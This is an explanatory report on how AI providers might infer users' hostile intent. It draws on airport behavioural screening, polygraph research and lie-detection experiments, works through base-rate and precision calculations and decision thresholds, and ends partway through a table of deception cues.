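# Inferring Malicious Intent in AI Users: Lessons from Behavioural Screening Programmes

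## What it means to infer hostile intent from behaviour

Companies that run AI chatbots and coding assistants try to work out which of their users mean harm. Someone who asks how nerve agents act on the body may be a chemistry student or a poisoner, and the company must decide whether to answer, refuse, close the account or call the police. Such decisions often depend on a judgement about hostile intent, meaning a plan or settled wish to cause serious harm. US security agencies call this "mal-intent". Nobody can observe intent directly, so a human reviewer has to infer it from cues, which are observable signs such as a gesture, a phrase or a pattern of requests. An intent classifier is any model or procedure that uses cues to label a user, a conversation or a request as showing hostile intent. A flag is the output that singles someone out for further action.

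Governments were trying to infer hostile intent from behaviour well before AI companies were. Under SPOT (Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques), for instance, officers of the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) watched airport queues for signs of stress, fear or deception. Psychologists have also run experiments on lie detection for about sixty years. Much of the evidence on inferring intent comes from this older work, in which people judged other people face to face.

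### Four things that are easy to confuse

A person can ask for help that could do damage, say something they know to be untrue, or show fear, anger or stress without having hostile intent. *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), a National Research Council review of US counterterrorism methods, gives the examples of a nervous passenger who may be late for a flight and a passenger who lies about a trip and may be hiding an affair. Conversely, an attacker with a valid ticket may be calm and have no need to lie.

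Official documents have blurred these distinctions. The Department of Homeland Security's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Experimental Testing of Project Hostile Intent Technology* (2008), which covers a project to have computers analyse video of people being questioned, refers to cues to "deception and/or hostile intent" as if one measurement could serve for both. The goal of SPOT, the behaviour detection programme run by the department's TSA, was to find people who intend harm, according to the US Government Accountability Office's audit *Aviation Security* (2013). When the auditors objected that research on lie detection gave SPOT little support, the department answered that SPOT looked for simple emotions such as fear and did not try to identify lying or terrorist acts. On that account, a flag means that a passenger looks afraid, and someone must still work out whether the fear comes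 from a plan to do harm.

In its defence, the department quoted a passage in which the National Research Council rated the scientific support for linking behavioural and bodily signs to mental states. The council found that support strongest for simple emotions, weak for deception, and "nonexistent" for terrorist intent and beliefs. The finding that favoured detecting fear therefore came with a warning against inferring intent from fear.

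In *Quest for Truth*, a study by the JASON group of scientists for the US Department of Defense, Keller-McNulty, Breaker and colleagues (2008) wanted assessments to separate desire, intent and the decision to act. A user who types that he would like his boss dead has expressed a desire, but the sentence does not show whether he has a plan or has resolved to carry it out.

### The chain from intent to cue

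A screener who watches for nervous passengers relies on hostile intent causing a mental or bodily state, the state causing a cue, and the screener reading the cue correctly. For example, the screener expects that a man in a security queue with a bomb in his bag will be frightened by his plan, that the fear will show in his face, and that a trained observer will notice it.

A traveller who intends harm may not be afraid. Keller-McNulty and colleagues point out that people who intend harm differ in how much stress and nervousness they show, and that some believe their mission is holy or justified. Even if the traveller is afraid, the fear may not show on their face. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* cites a pooled analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, in which people showed the facial expression that theory predicts for an emotion in only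 about 22% of the episodes when they felt it. *Faking It Isn’t Making It*, a later review, likewise calls the link between felt emotion and facial display "weak and variable". If the fear does show, an airport officer may read it as ordinary dislike of flying. Of 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said different officers can interpret certain behaviours differently.

Screening for fear in the face misses some bombers at each step, and the losses compound. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all bombers feel fear at the checkpoint, that fear shows in the face 22% of the time, and that officers recognise it in 80% of the faces that show it. Officers would then detect 0.5 × 0.22 × 0.8, or about 9%, of bombers from a frightened face. Screeners can try to do better by counting several cues, as SPOT officers did, but innocent passengers can show each added cue too.

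The screener also has to reason backwards from cue to intent, and innocent people get caught at this step. The National Research Council describes the relation as many-to-one, meaning that quite different states can produce the same pattern of bodily activity. A person who fidgets may have back pain. The Department of Homeland Security acknowledged that a hot room or a tight connection could produce cues similar to the ones it was looking for. Even if a screener could detect fear perfectly, they would still not know what caused it.

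Some reviewers of this evidence are less doubtful. *Using Behavioral Indicators to Help Detect Potential Violent Acts*, from the US research institute RAND, finds that behavioural cues are already useful as one part of a larger system for detecting attacks, but that methods for quantifying their potential are poorly developed.

### How to score a screener

Measuring that value requires a few terms, which a small table can illustrate. Suppose a screener examines 1,000 people, of whom 100 have hostile intent. An airport or an AI company should expect a far lower share, but this one keeps the numbers easy to follow.

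| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile intent | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No hostile intent | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the screened population that has hostile intent, here 100 of 1,000 people, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of people with hostile intent whom the screener flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of people without hostile intent whom the screener flags, here 90 of 900, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged people who have hostile intent, here 80 of 170, or 47%. Sensitivity and precision are easy to confuse, and the difference matters a good deal to the people who are flagged. Although this screener flags 80% of people with hostile intent, more than half of the people it flags have no such intent.

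The likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, here 80% / 10% = 8. A flag multiplies the odds of hostile intent by this ratio. The odds were 100 to 900, or 1 to 9, before the flag and are 8 to 9 after it, which matches the 80 and 90 in the table. If attackers were rarer, the ratio could stay at 8 while precision fell steeply.

Filling in such a table requires ground truth, which means knowing, independently of the test, whether each person lied or had hostile intent. Laboratory experimenters have it because they told some participants to lie. A bank that suspects card fraud can often get it by contacting the customer. The National Research Council notes that it is rarely available for terrorism, largely because there are so few terrorists.

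Agencies and companies cannot observe intent, so they use a proxy outcome, a measurable event such as an arrest or a banned account. Keller-McNulty and colleagues object to proponents who count drug smugglers and people with outstanding warrants as successes for a method meant to find covert combatants. A banned account can be an even worse proxy. If the company banned the user because its classifier flagged them, counting the ban as a correct detection compares the classifier with its own output.

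Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which different judges give the same case the same label. It is easier to measure than accuracy because it needs no ground truth, but it is easily mistaken for accuracy. Two officers who believe that liars fidget will give a fidgeting passenger the same label, and both may be wrong.

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of hostile intent for a stated use. The definition includes the use because a test can be valid for one use but not another. For example, the National Research Council judged the polygraph better than chance at detecting lies about a specific incident, but unacceptable for general screening.

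### What an officer sees and what an AI provider sees

According to GAO, TSA said a SPOT officer needed less than 30 seconds to observe an average passenger. In that time the officer looked at the passenger's face, body and general appearance, perhaps exchanged a few words, and added up points from a list of 94 signs. A passenger who reached the threshold then had a pat-down, a bag search and a casual conversation, which took 13 minutes on average.

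Screeners turned to the body because people control it less well than their words. Asking people might be the easiest way to learn what they plan, as the National Research Council remarks, but attackers lie. An AI provider that deals in text cannot observe a user's face or pulse, so it has to rely on words, which the user can choose at leisure.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that analyse what users write and how their accounts behave. A message that seems harmless by itself may look different within a long conversation or beside the same user's other conversations. Some users state a plan outright, which officers screening strangers in a queue cannot count on. OpenAI accepts that users who never mention a target, a means or a time may still pose an imminent risk.

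Inferring intent from text also involves fewer steps. When a burglar asks how to defeat a particular lock, the request comes directly from a need his plan creates, and he does not have to feel or show fear. The inference becomes unreliable when people with no such plan make the same request.

Many requests in computer security are dual-use, meaning they serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". A tester hired to probe a bank's login page can send that sentence, and so can a thief who has stolen the bank's code. If testers and thieves are equally likely to send it, its likelihood ratio is 1, and the sentence alone gives even the most capable classifier no evidence about intent.

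Permission distinguishes legitimate security testing from an attack. OpenAI reserves its trusted access scheme for work on systems that the user owns, operates or has explicit authorisation to test, which depends on contracts rather than the wording of a request. Applicants must therefore supply identification and details of their professional use, though OpenAI does not expect this to prevent all misuse (*Request Daybreak Access*). Refusing everyone would not solve the problem, because restrictions on such requests also obstruct the people who repair software.

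*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 115 sets of prompts, written with the help of language models. Each set keeps the underlying task fixed and varies only the purpose that the wording suggests, among benign, dual-use and malicious. Human annotators accepted nearly all the labels, including 97.8% of those for the dual-use prompts. The design neatly separates a risky topic from a hostile purpose. But the labels describe the purpose a prompt conveys, which may differ from the user's own, because a malicious user can send the benign version.

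### What may follow a flag

A provider can respond to a flag in several ways, listed here from the mildest to the most severe.

1. **A more cautious answer.** The model helps but leaves out operational detail, or turns the request towards a safer task. Uppaal and colleagues found that high-level answers on the original risky topic were often still unsafe, while answers that first recast the task crossed the line much less often.
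2. **Refusal.** The model declines to help with the request, and the user keeps the account.
3. **Human review.** Trained staff read the flagged conversation in context. OpenAI gives as its reason that automated systems may pick up a signal without fully capturing "intent or nuance".
4. **A ban.** The company closes the account and may close the same person's other accounts. OpenAI lets users appeal.
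5. **A police referral.** The company reports the user to law enforcement. OpenAI does so when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others. (SPOT officers also "referred" passengers, but in the first instance only to extra screening.)

A wrong flag may delay a security tester by a few minutes if it leads to a hedged answer, but a police referral may lead to officers visiting the tester's home. Evidence that justifies a hedged answer may not justify a referral. The National Research Council made a similar distinction for data mining, the automated search of large databases for suspicious patterns. It said authorities should never arrest or search anyone, or deny anyone rights, based on such a result alone.

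### How far the airport comparison holds

Airport screening is informative for AI because the two problems have the same structure. In both, screeners look for behavioural cues in a large and overwhelmingly harmless population, the few real attackers have reason to hide those cues, and the screeners may never learn whether a person they flagged meant harm. Weak proxy outcomes and inconsistent judges can mislead the owner of an AI classifier as well as an airport authority.

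Findings about particular cues carry over much less well; whether liars fidget, for example, has no bearing on a typed conversation. A conversation also leaves a full record, so several judges can label it independently and researchers can return to it if the truth emerges later. But airport officers can check their suspicions more easily. A bag search can establish within minutes whether a nervous passenger is carrying a weapon, whereas a reviewer who opens a flagged conversation mostly finds more text.

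The largest difference between AI providers and airport screeners is that a provider may supply the means of harm, while an officer who lets a passenger through supplies nothing. If a model writes a working exploit, the user gains a tool that the company may have good reason to withhold whatever the user intends. The company therefore often needs to judge only the request when it refuses. But it has to make a claim about the person, as the airport screeners did, if it bans or reports someone as a would-be attacker.

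## Base rates: why most flags are wrong when attackers are rare

Before a company bans a user or reports them to the police as a would-be attacker, it needs to know the precision of its flags. Precision depends on how common attackers are among users as well as how good the classifier is. When attackers are very rare, even an excellent classifier flags many more innocent people than guilty ones.

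### Deriving precision

Suppose a classifier screens N people. Let p be the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate. Of the N people, Np have hostile intent, and the classifier flags a share s of them, which makes Nps true flags. The other N(1 − p) people have no hostile intent, and the classifier flags a share f of them, which makes N(1 − p)f false flags. Precision is true flags divided by all flags. N cancels, leaving:

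precision = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that monitor AI agents, gives a worked example in which 8 of every 100 queries are malicious and the detector has 90% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate. The detector's precision is 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.092), or 44%, so more than half of its flags are wrong.

Dividing true flags by false flags, instead of by all flags, gives the odds that a flag is right:

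ps / ((1 − p)f) = (s / f) × (p / (1 − p))

This is why a flag multiplies the odds of hostile intent by the likelihood ratio. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) explains how doctors use the same rule to interpret medical tests. The detector above has a likelihood ratio of 9, and the odds before a flag are 8 to 92. The odds after a flag are therefore 72 to 92, which is again a probability of 44%.

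The odds form shows that a flag is more likely right than wrong only if the likelihood ratio exceeds the number of innocent users per attacker. That number is 999 if one user in 1,000 is an attacker, and 999,999 if one in a million is.

### A hypothetical classifier for 1.2 billion users

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. Every other number in this example is hypothetical. Suppose that one user in a million, or 1,200 people, is planning serious violence. A classifier screens every user once a week, with a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

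The classifier flags 1,140 of the 1,200 planners and misses 60. It also flags 0.1% of the remaining 1,199,998,800 users, or about 1.2 million innocent people. Its precision is 1,140 / 1,201,139, or just under 0.1%, so about one flagged user in 1,050 is planning violence.

This would be a remarkably good classifier. Its likelihood ratio is 950, so a flag raises the probability that a user is planning violence from one in a million to about one in 1,050. The flag is strong evidence, but the probability is still low because it started so low. Overall accuracy is close to meaningless when almost everyone is innocent. The classifier classifies about 99.9% of users correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would classify about 99.9999% of them correctly.

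Repeated screening increases the harm to innocent users. If each week's errors were independent, a weekly false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 5% of innocent users at least once in a year, or about 60 million people. In practice the errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as crime novelists and people who study terrorism. Fewer innocent users would then be flagged, but those who were would be under suspicion almost all the time.

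### Base rate against false positive rate

The next table keeps sensitivity at 95% and varies the other two quantities. Each cell gives the precision.

| Base rate | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 0.1% | False positive rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 49% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.94% | 8.7% | 49% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.095% | 0.94% | 8.7% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.0095% | 0.095% | 0.94% |

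A tenfold fall in the base rate lowers precision as much as a tenfold rise in the false positive rate, which is why the same values recur along the diagonals. Sensitivity has little effect by comparison. Raising it from 95% to 100% would lift precision in the 1.2-billion-user example only from 0.095% to 0.1%.

Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, show the same pattern for a hypothetical defence against callers who use AI to impersonate someone. The defence stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of legitimate calls. When 1% of calls are attacks, its precision, the share of its interventions that are correct, is 47.6%. Precision drops to 8.3% at a base rate of 0.1%, or roughly eleven false alarms for every attack stopped, and to 0.9% at a base rate of 0.01%. Cutting wrongful interruptions to 0.1% of legitimate calls raises precision at the 0.1%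 base rate to 47.4%. The usual summary score for a detector, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), would not change as attacks became rarer, because it measures only how well the detector ranks attacks above legitimate calls. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports a similar drop for a real detector of malicious instructions hidden in text, whose precision falls from 89% to 7% as attacks go from 10% to 0.1% of the traffic.

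Even if equal proportional changes in the base rate and the false positive rate have equal effects, the base rate matters more in practice because it varies much more widely. It may be one in two among suspects in a criminal case and one in a million among chatbot users. An engineer who cuts the false positive rate a hundredfold has done very well but has made up for only a small part of that difference.

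It is also hard to show that a false positive rate is low enough. If a classifier flags none of 1,000 innocent test cases, its false positive rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million innocent cases with no false flags.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The best-known calculation of this kind for security screening is in the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). The council imagined giving polygraph tests to 10,000 government employees, 10 of whom were spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and considered this better than polygraphs achieve in practice. An agency can choose how suspicious a reading must be before an employee fails, and the council worked out the results for two thresholds. The last column of the table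 is calculated from the council's figures.

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 | 4.9% |

The stricter standard for failing an employee raises precision tenfold, but the agency then catches two spies instead of eight. Although the test now classifies over 99.5% of employees correctly, 95% of those who fail are still loyal. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only a more accurate test can reduce both.

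Passing the test is weak evidence that an employee is not a spy when the threshold is set to limit false alarms. An employee with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a spy before the test still has about a 1 in 1,245 chance after passing it. The National Research Council nevertheless found a widespread belief among counterintelligence officials that a pass "cleared" an employee. An AI company that sets its classifier to flag very few users would make the same mistake if it treated the rest as safe.

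The council concluded that agencies should use a failed screening test, if at all, only to trigger further investigation, and never as the basis for a decision about someone's job. It accepted that polygraph screening may deter spies or prompt confessions because employees believe it works, but it found surprisingly little research on whether such deterrence occurs. A provider could defend its classifier in the same way. But deterrence depends on what would-be attackers believe about the classifier, and it is not evidence that a particular flagged user is guilty.

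### When a mostly wrong flag still justifies acting

A flag with low precision can still be useful. People evacuate buildings for fire alarms that are nearly always false, because leaving is a minor inconvenience and staying in a real fire could kill them. Similarly, a flag is useful if the probability of hostile intent is high enough to justify the particular action taken in response.

Let B be the benefit of acting on a guilty person, compared with leaving that person alone, and C the cost of acting on an innocent one. If a flagged user has hostile intent with probability p (now the probability after the flag), acting brings an expected benefit of pB and an expected cost of (1 − p)C. Acting is worthwhile when pB > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

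p > C / (B + C)

The rule comes from medicine. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) uses this kind of reasoning to decide when a doctor should treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the same formula as 1 / (1 + B/H), where H is the net harm of treating a healthy patient.

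Suppose the model responds to the hypothetical flag, which has a precision of 0.095%, by giving a more cautious answer. A chemistry student loses some detail and perhaps ten minutes, while a poisoner may lose something he needs. If the benefit of hampering a real planner is 10,000 times the harm of annoying an innocent user, a cautious answer is justified when the flag's precision is above 1/10,001, or about 0.01%. The flag is wrong 99.9% of the time, but its precision is still more than nine times that threshold.

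A police referral harms an innocent person far more, and a record of the suspicion may last for years. If referring a real planner does 100 times as much good as referring an innocent person does harm, a referral is justified only when the chance that the user is a planner is above 1/101, or about 1%. For a user raised by the same flag, the chance is about a tenth of that.

Both ratios are invented, and someone could reasonably reply that preventing a massacre is worth far more than 100 wrongful visits from the police. Nixon and colleagues offer a way to handle such disagreements without putting a value on every outcome. They rearrange the formula to find how large B/C would have to be to justify acting at a given probability p, which is (1 − p)/p. In one of their cases, a healthy woman has bacteria in her urine and a 6% chance of developing symptoms. To justify antibiotics, leaving her untreated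 would have to be about 16 times as harmful as treating her needlessly, and they recommend waiting.

For the hypothetical flag, (1 − p)/p is about 1,050, the number of innocent users flagged for each planner. Anyone who wants to refer every flagged user to the police has to accept referring that many innocent people to catch one planner. Some people might, if the planner would otherwise kill dozens. But the benefit of a referral depends on what the police can do with it, and no police force could investigate 1.2 million new suspects a week. Because the formula treats each case separately, it does not account for each report becoming less useful as the company reports more people. It also compares referral only with doing nothing, when the company could look more closely at the user first.

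Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same uncertainty twice, which is also a risk here. Many people who plan violence never carry it out. A company can account for this by letting p be the probability of a plan and reducing B to reflect the chance that the plan is never carried out, or by letting p be the probability of an attack and leaving B unchanged. If it uses the probability of an attack and also reduces B, it will act too seldom.

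The National Research Council was sceptical of measuring all such harms on one scale. It thought reasonable people could disagree about how to weigh staff morale against a slightly better chance of catching a spy, and it advised against trusting attempts to quantify the relevant values. But it accepted the underlying logic that a threshold that flags more people makes sense where false positives do little harm. It noted that wrongly turning away a nuclear physicist probably does more harm than wrongly turning away a baggage screener.

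### Screening where attackers are more common

A company can also try to raise the base rate by screening fewer people. Ho and colleagues suggest running checks only at high-value decision points, such as a request for a large bank transfer, because attackers concentrate there. A higher base rate can make a flag far more likely to be correct. The National Research Council considered a polygraph procedure with an accuracy index of 0.80 that caught half of all liars. Among criminal suspects with a 50% chance of being guilty, 81% of those who failed would be lying, compared with only 0.4% among employees with a 1 in 1,000 chance.

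But the smaller group must contain a higher share of attackers, not just people who could do more damage. A commission on FBI security recommended polygraph tests only for staff who might pose the greatest risk to national security, claiming this would minimise the risk of false positives. The council replied that testing fewer people reduces the number of false positives but does not make any single positive result more trustworthy. Officials with access to the most sensitive secrets could do the most harm as spies, but they are not necessarily more likely to be spies.

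The obvious users for an AI provider to screen are those who ask about dangerous subjects. Suppose that 1.2 million of the 1.2 billion users ask for practical details about weapons in a given week, and that they include 720 of the 1,200 planners. The base rate in this group is 0.06%, which is 600 times the rate among all users. If the classifier had the same error rates as before, it would flag 684 planners and about 1,200 innocent people, for a precision of 36%.

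But the classifier would probably perform worse on this group, because its innocent members are hunters, novelists, chemists and worried parents, whose conversations resemble those of planners more than most users' conversations do. If the false positive rate among them were 2% instead of 0.1%, the classifier would flag about 24,000 innocent people and precision would fall to 2.8%. That is still about 30 times the precision of screening everyone, but the provider would miss the 480 planners who did not ask about weapons that week.

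*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measures this effect in software that detects AI agents under an attacker's control. When attacks made up 2% of cases, one detector's precision was 11.7% if all the other cases were ordinary, and 3.9% if they were all "hard negatives", which are non-attacks that are difficult to tell from attacks. A false positive rate measured on ordinary traffic can therefore mislead a company that runs its classifier only on suspicious traffic. The reverse error is also possible, and Ho and colleagues advise adjusting results from deliberately difficult test cases to match the traffic a system will meet in use.

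### Adding a second stage

Doctors test for rare diseases in stages. They give many people a cheap test, such as a mammogram, expect most positive results to be false, and then check those results with a more accurate but more invasive test, such as a biopsy. An AI company can do something similar by having staff review the conversations that its classifier flags.

If the reviewers' errors are independent of the classifier's, the likelihood ratios of the two stages multiply. Independence means that flagged innocent users are no more likely to mislead a reviewer than other innocent users, and that flagged planners are no easier or harder to recognise than other planners. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of planners and wrongly confirm 1% of innocent users, a likelihood ratio of 90. They would keep 1,026 of the classifier's 1,140 true flags and about 12,000 of its 1.2 million false flags, which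 would raise precision from 0.095% to 7.9%.

Independence between the classifier's errors and the reviewers' is a strong assumption. The classifier perhaps flagged innocent users because they were writing violent fiction without saying so, and the same text may mislead a person. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 30% of the false flags, 360,000 innocent people would remain flagged and precision would be about 0.3%. If they confirmed every flag, the review would add nothing, however many reviewers took part. A company should therefore measure its reviewers' error rate on conversations that the classifier has already flagged, because their error rate on ordinary conversations would understate how often they get flagged ones wrong.

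New evidence is the most promising way to make errors less dependent. A contract that authorises a security test, or a record of the user's earlier work, can settle a doubt that another reading of the same conversation cannot. A second language model that reads the same words may well make the same mistakes as the first. Human judgement can also be unreliable, since people trying to tell whether someone is lying are right only about 54% of the time. That accuracy would give a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 if they erred equally often with liars and truth-tellers.

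The National Research Council observed that polygraph examiners agree with a colleague's verdict more often when they see it before giving their own, which makes the process look more reliable but probably makes the final decision less accurate. A reviewer who sees the classifier's score before reading the conversation is open to the same bias.

Even a good second stage has drawbacks. Each stage misses some attackers, so the combined sensitivity in the example with independent errors is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. If each review took ten minutes, 1.2 million reviews a week would occupy about 5,000 full-time reviewers, who would be reading the private conversations of people nearly all of whom had done nothing wrong. Pauker and Kassirer's method accounts for the drawbacks of testing by using two thresholds. A doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, treat without further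 testing above the upper one, and test only in between.

The council found no follow-up test that could confirm or rule out a positive polygraph result, as a biopsy can after a suspicious mammogram. It understood that when US Department of Energy employees failed the polygraph, detailed investigation almost always cleared them, unless they had confessed during the examination. We would expect this if nearly all the positives were false, but it would also happen if investigators were unable to find the spies.

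### Why nobody knows the base rate

All of these calculations require a base rate, and no AI company knows how many of its users have hostile intent. Investigators may find a user's conversations after an attack or an arrest, but those cases leave out users who were never caught or who gave up their plans.

A company cannot simply count flags either. The share of users it flags, q, is ps + (1 − p)f, with p once more the base rate. Solving for the base rate gives:

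p = (q − f) / (s − f)

With the hypothetical classifier, q would be 0.1% if there were no planners and 0.100095% if one user in a million were a planner. Nearly all the flags are false in both cases, and the planners raise q by less than one part in a thousand. If the company underestimated its false positive rate by one part in a thousand, its estimate of the number of planners would roughly double. Measuring the false positive rate that finely would take about a billion users whom the company knew to be innocent.

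The base rate also depends on what the company counts. The National Research Council noted that far more employees disclose classified information to someone unauthorised, such as in "pillow talk", than commit espionage. Many more users will likewise attempt a petty fraud than plan a murder. The share of users with hostile intent in a week also differs from the share in a year, and from the share of messages sent with hostile intent. *PreAct-Bench* takes its 8% from studies of malicious queries to chatbots and uses it as a stand-in for how often AI agents misbehave, while acknowledging that the two rates differ. Neither rate is an estimate of how many people are planning serious violence, and a company that used the 8% as one would greatly overstate the precision of its flags.

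Screening can change the base rate. In an appendix on decision analysis, the National Research Council assumes that tougher screening makes an employee less likely to be a spy, because it makes spying less attractive. Attackers who expect an AI company to report them may likewise move to a service that does not. The company would then have fewer attackers among its users, and a larger share of its flags would be wrong.

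It is still possible to set rough limits on the base rate. The council noted that the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. It reasoned that even if there were ten times as many serious threats as the press had reported, the base rate in the security agencies would almost certainly be far below 1%. Ho and colleagues recommend reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates, and separately for kinds of request with different base rates.

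A company can often decide how to respond to a flag knowing only a range for the base rate. With a likelihood ratio of 950 and the invented costs above, a cautious answer is worthwhile if more than about one user in 9.5 million is planning serious violence, and an immediate police referral is worthwhile only if more than about one in 95,000 is. If the plausible range runs from one in a million to one in 200,000, the company should give the cautious answer and should not refer anyone on the flag alone. If the range extends up to one in 10,000, whether to refer depends on the true rate, which the company does not know.

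## Experiments on people judging lies and intentions

Nobody knows the base rate of hostile intent, but researchers can measure the likelihood ratio of a human judge. They have mostly studied lies, because an experimenter can ask a volunteer to lie but not to truly intend serious harm. The experiments test whether people can tell that a stranger is lying, which is a narrower question than whether the stranger means harm. They are directly relevant to a reviewer at an AI company who is judging a user's stated reason for a request, such as that a bank has hired him to test its login page. They are much less relevant when a user openly asks how to hurt someone, since that user may not have lied.

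### The standard experiment

An experimenter asks some volunteers, usually students, to make true or false statements about their opinions, a film they have watched or a theft they have just staged. Other volunteers then watch recordings and label each statement a truth or a lie. In most experiments half the statements are lies, so someone who guesses will be right 50% of the time.

Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006) pooled 206 published and unpublished documents in which 24,483 judges assessed statements by 4,435 people. In a typical study, 41 judges each assessed 16 speakers, and a typical statement lasted 52 seconds. The analysis excluded judges who knew the speaker, had been trained by the experimenters or could use an aid such as a polygraph. The results therefore apply to people judging strangers on the spot, much as airport officers do.

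The judges were right 54% of the time. They correctly classified 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, because they tended to believe what they heard. Accuracy varied little between studies. Group averages ranged from 31% to 73%, but many groups were small, and Bond and DePaulo attribute the occasional high score to chance. In studies where judges caught more lies, they also disbelieved more truths (a correlation of −0.53). Those judges were mostly more suspicious, not more skilful, so a manager who tells reviewers to be more vigilant should expect them to catch more malicious users but also to wrongly suspect more innocent ones.

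Bond and DePaulo found that people have some ability to detect lies. Judges' assessments of truths and lies differed by about 0.4 standard deviations, which is larger than about 60% of the effects that social psychologists study. The difference can be this large with only 54% accuracy because judges vary so little that even a slight advantage over guessing is large relative to the spread among them. The accuracy rate matters more than the effect size to someone facing a single verdict.

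### What a verdict of "lying" is worth

Judges called 47.55% of lies (the sensitivity) and 38.66% of truths (the false positive rate) lies. A verdict of "lying", used as a flag, therefore has a likelihood ratio of 47.55 / 38.66, or about 1.23. A verdict of "truthful" has a ratio of 52.45 / 61.34, or about 0.86. The table applies both ratios to three levels of prior suspicion.

| Chance of lying before the verdict | After "lying" | After "truthful" |
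|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 46% |
| 10% | 12% | 8.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 813 | 1 in 1,169 |

The verdict barely changes the probability in any row. If a person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of lying, 34 judges with independent errors would all have to say "lying" before that person was more likely than not to be lying. More judges would be needed if their errors were correlated, as is likely when they watch the same recording.

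Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, has long questioned what the 54% means. His truth-default theory holds that people presume others are honest, which makes sense if most of what they hear is true. That habit leads to more errors in experiments where half the statements are lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data from this perspective. The "veracity effect" is judges' tendency to identify truths more accurately than lies, which makes their overall accuracy depend on the proportion of lies in the experiment.

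Bond and DePaulo's error rates support the objection. At those rates, accuracy would be about 61% if nearly everyone told the truth and 48% if nearly everyone lied. The higher figure is of little use to a screener, because the judges achieve it by tending to believe people. Given 999 honest travellers and one liar, a judge with those rates would accuse about 386 honest travellers and would be slightly more likely to miss the liar than to catch him.

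Real screeners accuse a far smaller share of people than the judges in these experiments do, but the results also suggest how well screeners might perform. Bond and DePaulo estimated that lies and truths differ by 0.24 standard deviations in how honest they seem to a judge. If impressions of both follow bell curves with the same spread, a judge who accuses only 1% of truth-tellers will catch about 1.8% of liars. The likelihood ratio rises to 1.8, but the judge misses more than 98% of the lies.

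### Watching, listening and reading

Judges who saw speakers on silent video were right 50.5% of the time, almost exactly chance. Accuracy was 53.0% for judges who only heard the speakers and 54.0% for those who had both picture and sound. In ten comparisons within the same experiments, people who read a transcript were more accurate than people who watched without sound. Bond and DePaulo found no significant difference in accuracy among reading a transcript, listening, and watching with sound.

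What little judges can detect seems to come mostly from the words, so a reviewer who reads a chat is not obviously at a disadvantage compared with an officer who can see the speaker. But the transcripts recorded speech, and someone typing to a chatbot can revise a lie before sending it. Across 24 comparisons, judges were slightly worse at telling lies from truths when the statements had been prepared.

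A user's earlier conversations may give a provider one small advantage. Judges who had already seen a speaker were right 55.9% of the time, compared with 52.3% for those who had not. However, familiarity also made judges more inclined to believe the speaker.

The visual findings explain some of the trouble with airport screening. People watching silent video believed 54% of speakers who had no particular reason to care about being believed, but only 47% of those who did. Bond and DePaulo conclude that people who badly want to be believed look deceptive whether or not they are lying. Motivation had no detectable effect on how truthful people sounded, and there is no reason to expect someone reading text to make this error.

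### Weak cues

Judges might do badly because liars behave much like people telling the truth. DePaulo and colleagues tested this in *Cues to Deception* (2003) by pooling results on 158 cues from 120 samples of people. Levine (2018), in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*, lists the 26 cues for which that analysis had at least ten studies. Only eight differed significantly between lies and truths. The table gives some of the strongest and weakest cues. The effect size, d, is the difference between the average lie and the average truth in standard deviations, and a minus sign means lies showed less of the cue.

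| Cue | Studies | d | Where a judge would find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of details | 24 | −0.30 | Words |
| Sounding uncertain | 10 | +0.30 | Words and voice |
| Appearing nervous | 16 | +0.27 | Body and voice |
| Vocal tension | 10 | +0.26 | Voice |
| Vocal pitch | 21 | +0.21 | Voice |
| Fidgeting | 14 | +0.16 | Body |
| Length of response | 49 | −0.03 | Words |
| References to oneself | 12 | −0.03 | Words |
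| Eye contact | 32 | +0.01 | Face |
| Hand movements | 29 | 0.00 | Body |
| Smiling | 27 | 0.00 | Face |

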